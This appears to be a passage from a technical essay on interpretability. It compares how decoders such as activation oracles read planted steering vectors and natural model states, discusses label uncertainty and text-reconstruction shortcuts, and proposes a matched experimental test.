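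Steering may also help a separate decoder. An activation oracle adds the target's activation to its own activations, so a strong "bread" vector might make it write about bread whatever it is asked. A tester could check this by asking the oracle a question unrelated to the activation. A faint natural state would have little of this steering effect.

### Steering vectors and the activations they replace

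A planted vector that changes the model's behaviour may still not resemble a state the model would form. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the two directly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt by changing the activation at the last token.

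The table shows how much each change favoured the right answer. A score of 1 means the change favoured it as much as replacing the last token's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers with those from the correct prompt.

| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Add the steering vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Add it at the size of the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
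| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |

At full size, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the two versions of a prompt. They changed the answer without recreating the activation the model would have computed. A decoder that named the task from such a vector would have had a far stronger signal than is normally present at that point in the model.

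These ratios probably exaggerate how weak natural states are. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, where the last token may not yet have represented the task, since the model could bring it in from the examples in later layers. The reference score doesn't show whether the task was present that early, because it includes replacing the final layer's activation, which determines the answer by itself. The study also covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well.

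An experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that a planted state can work like a natural one if the tester measures its size and direction from the model's own activations. They trained a model to write down the state of a simple system after each move. They then changed one part of that state inside the activation and left the written text alone. To make the change, they used the difference between the model's average activations for the old and new values. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another.

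Even two vectors of equal length may not be comparable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that random control vectors usually match a planted vector in length but not in how much they disrupt the model. A tester should therefore also check how much each vector changes the model's predictions.

### How certain is the label?

A wrong label makes a correct reading count as an error. Suppose a decoder reads 90% of both planted and natural states correctly, but 2% of the planted labels and 25% of the natural ones are wrong. The decoder then scores about 88% on planted states and 68% on natural ones. The difference in label errors, not encoding, causes this gap of about 20 points.

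For a planted vector, part of the uncertainty comes from the number of examples used to compute it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses the ratio

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (variance₊ + variance₋)

where μ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and each variance is the total over all dimensions. If there are n independent examples in each group, random error makes up about 1/(n·SNR) of the vector's squared length. With 64 examples and an SNR of 0.1, that is 1/6.4, or 16%, and the cosine similarity with the error-free vector is about √0.84 = 0.92.

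In the study's artificial data, where the true direction was known, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the computed vector matched the true direction. But the ratio doesn't reveal a consistent mistake, and it can even be higher when a "bread" vector is partly a "kitchen" vector.

Labels for natural states are usually less certain than labels for planted ones. Denamganaï distinguishes between truths about the input text, about what the activation contains, and about the model's whole process, such as its plans. Only the first kind can be checked without already knowing what is inside the model, and auditors mostly need the third. Asking the model for a label doesn't solve this. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that when models gave their own internal states numerical ratings, those ratings often matched a probe for a different concept better than the probe for the concept being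 rated.

Scoring can also confuse a state's content with its source. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process both images and text often stopped reporting a planted concept when the input also included a real image. Replacing the image's activations with those of a plain grey image by layer 15 restored the reports. When the replacement came later, the models frequently described the planted concept as visible in the picture. A test that only counts reports of an injected thought would score this as a miss, even though the answer included the concept.

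### Familiar and unfamiliar activations

Any planted state is, strictly speaking, new to a decoder trained on natural activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the activation that results from adding a steering vector. The possible prompts form a countable set, so they reach only isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point almost never lands on another. If a tester chooses a vector that does land on another point, the activations differ again at the next token because the earlier text is different.

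However, an exact match is a very strict standard. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation would also produce a state that no prompt produces, yet the change would be too small to affect any decoder. Mishra and colleagues also searched three models for prompts whose activations came close to the steered ones and found none, but this is weaker evidence than the proof because nobody can search all prompts.

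Hahami and colleagues' training experiment shows more clearly how much familiarity matters. They trained Llama-1B to identify which of ten sentences contained a planted vector. When they trained it on random vectors, its average accuracy on concept vectors was 14.9%, not far above the chance level of 10%. Training on concept vectors raised this to 60.6%. The test used the same kind of states both times, so the difference came from the training data. The model was reporting on its own states, but a separate decoder could also do badly on planted vectors merely because it had never trained on any.

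### Answers that the text gives away

With natural text, a decoder can succeed by reconstructing the target model's input and answering from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency. They trained a decoder called LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, and compared it with an ordinary copy of the same model that was given the text instead of the activations. On Llama, both averaged 64%. On Ministral, another open model, the decoder scored 61% and the copy given the text scored 68%.

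Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations and gave only this reconstruction to a text-only reader. The reader matched the decoder on most of the six tasks. A high score on such questions is therefore no evidence that the decoder reads anything beyond the text, though this result doesn't prove that the decoder works by reconstructing the text.

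A decoder can also answer correctly from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a decoder, LIT, on invented facts about fictional people, then gave it activations from a target model that had never learned them. LIT still answered 12 to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. But the scores were no lower than in a similar test with a target that did know the facts, so they show little about what the target knew. When only the target had learned a set of invented facts, LIT got none right. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did somewhat better on similar facts, so this failure is not inevitable.

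NLAs can use the same shortcut. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. On average, that NLA's descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Quoting could therefore account for most of its reconstruction score, although its other test scores were no worse.

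Planted concepts avoid this problem because the tester can choose a document unrelated to them. For natural states, the best remedy is to keep the text the same and change what came before it. Bauer and colleagues include such a test in AObench, a set of tests for oracles. The oracle receives activations from identical tokens in different contexts, and the tester checks whether its answers differ appropriately. The oracle could still be reconstructing text, because an activation may also carry words from the earlier context.

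Text-only readers can also look better than they should if the decoder gets too few activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The oracle needed about 20 activations to match a model that read the whole text.

### Four ways to create a test state

The available test states differ in what the tester controls.

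| Test state | What the tester holds fixed | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Single added vector | The text, and the direction and strength of the addition | What else the vector contains, and what later layers do with it |
| Activation copied from another prompt | A whole activation at its natural strength | Which of its features is the right answer, and how it fits the surrounding tokens |
| Fine-tuned secret | The secret, and a text that need not mention it | The secret's strength and position, and other changes from fine-tuning |
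| State induced by a prompt | The model's weights and normal processing | Whether the state forms, how strong it is, and what the text gives away |

An added vector gives the clearest evidence that a report depends on the state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same and moved the vector from one position to another, so any change in the report had to come from the activations. The other three test states rarely allow such a clean comparison.

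A copied activation has realistic content, but it contains hundreds of features and the tester has to decide which one counts. It may also have no effect on its own if the state depends on other tokens or later layers, as in the translation task. If the decoder reads the activation directly, copying it into a second prompt adds nothing.

Fine-tuned secrets may be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes and could identify the purpose from activations on unrelated text. It concludes that the traces left by this training are artificially strong, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data into the fine-tuning as possible. The trace can also be concentrated in a few positions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions of activations from the start of the assistant's turn mentioned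 the secret word far more often than descriptions of activations from anywhere else.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide a way to measure how far fine-tuning has moved an activation:

shift = (mean squared difference between fine-tuned and original activations) / (normal variance between prompts)

The shift is measured after scaling all activations to the same length. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning changed the activation about as much as switching to a different neutral prompt would. The measure doesn't isolate the effect of the secret, but a large shift would suggest that the test state is unnaturally strong.

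States induced by a prompt are the closest to what auditors care about, and the hardest to label. One useful kind depends on what the model would have done under a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question and checked whether it would have answered correctly without the hint. They then tested how well an NLA revealed whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. Every prompt contains a hint, so reconstructing the text isn't enough. Scores stopped improving early in training, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done.

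### A matched test

No published study appears to compare planted and natural versions of the same state at the same strength, but existing experiments provide most of what such a comparison would need. The natural state could come from Lindsey's task in which a model copies a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word. The decoder would receive activations only from the copied sentence, which is the same whether the word is "aquariums" or "volcanoes".

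Let h₀ be the activation at one token when the instruction names no word, and h₁ the activation at the same token when it names "aquariums". Let v be the "aquariums" direction, computed from other sentences and scaled to length 1. The difference then splits into two parts:

h₁ − h₀ = av + r

Here a is the natural strength along v, and r is everything else that changed, at right angles to v. If the difference has length 2 and a is 0.6, the known direction accounts for only 0.36/4, or 9%, of its squared length. The tester can now give the decoder three activations:

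- natural: h₁ = h₀ + av + r
- planted at natural strength: h₀ + av
- planted at the usual strength: h₀ + mv, where m is the length of a typical activation

The first two differ only by r, and the last two only by strength, so the overall gap splits as well:

usual − natural = (usual − matched) + (matched − natural)

Suppose the decoder correctly identifies the word in 90% of trials when it is planted at the usual strength, 35% when it is planted at the natural state's strength, and 30% when it occurs naturally. Strength then accounts for 55 points of the 60-point gap, and other differences between the planted and natural states account for 5. If the score at matched strength were 85% instead, strength would account for 5 points and the other differences for 55.

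The tester should add the vector at the layer the decoder reads. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA was more reliable at naming concepts planted at layer 12 when it read activations from layers 12 and 18 than when it read them from layer 24, even though it had been trained on layer 24.

The next step is to add several known vectors to h₀ at natural strengths, so that the tester knows everything that was added. Blasi Núñez and colleagues came close to this with word analogies. Besides the analogy's answer, the NLAs' descriptions included one of the two added words in 27 to 34% of cases and the other in 45 to 78%. But the researchers added whole activations rather than separate features, and didn't vary the strengths. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations whose features are completely known. These would suit the probes but not the decoder, because the directions would have no meaning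 to a language model.

To test a curved state, the tester could have the model think about a day of the week while copying the sentence. The tester would first have to use a probe to confirm that the days still lie on a circle during this task. The comparison group would be seven unrelated words with separate directions, planted so that the closest two are as far apart as neighbouring days. To plant a day, the tester would again have to replace another one.

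Every reader should receive the same activation, as in Gong and colleagues' comparison of Concept Lens with Oracle Lens. Three baselines are needed:

- A linear probe shows whether a weighted sum is enough to read the state.
- A small nonlinear probe, tested on sentences and contexts it hasn't seen, shows whether the information is there in a more complicated form.
- A text-only reader should do no better than chance on the copied sentence. A second copy that sees the instruction as well shows how much a decoder could gain by reconstructing it.

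The decoder could still be reconstructing the word from the instruction, because the copied sentence's activations may carry that instruction. To check, the tester could add prompts that mention aquariums but tell the model not to think about them. Lindsey found weaker alignment with the concept under this kind of instruction, so a decoder that named the word equally often under both instructions would probably be reading the instruction.

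The tester should collect both free answers and choices from a list, and include trials with no word and unrelated questions to measure guessing. With 400 independent trials per condition, a difference between 35% and 25% would be about three standard errors. Trials with the same word aren't independent, though, so a hundred words with four sentences each would be much better than four words with a hundred sentences.

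### What each view predicts

The three views predict different patterns, although none of them rules out a contribution from the others.

| Comparison | Planted vectors make decoders look too accurate | Trained decoders can cope | The limit is what can be put into words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural against matched planting | Natural is no better, and worse if r adds interference or holds part of the state | Natural is at least as good | About equal if both contain the same reportable part |
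| More vectors in the mixture | Accuracy falls steadily, as it does for a simple projection | Accuracy stays close to the best probe | The choice of concepts matters more than their number |
| Days against separate directions | More errors for days, mostly between neighbours | No difference | No difference, because every day has a name |
| Decoder against probes | The linear probe also struggles | The decoder matches the best probe | Both probes succeed where the decoder fails |

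If the linear probe fails and the nonlinear probe succeeds, the state is probably encoded nonlinearly. If both fail, the information may be missing, or the probes may have had too few examples. Results from Bauer and colleagues suggest the decoder will have little advantage. Even the oracles they trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

If both probes succeeded and the decoder failed, the result would fit the third view, but poor training could also produce it. To tell these explanations apart, the tester could split the natural difference into its J-space part and the remainder, scale both to the same length, and plant each one. If the decoder named the word only from the J-space part while a probe could read both, the form of the state would be the likely cause. The tester could then train the decoder on some remainders and test it on new words to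 see whether that limit is permanent.
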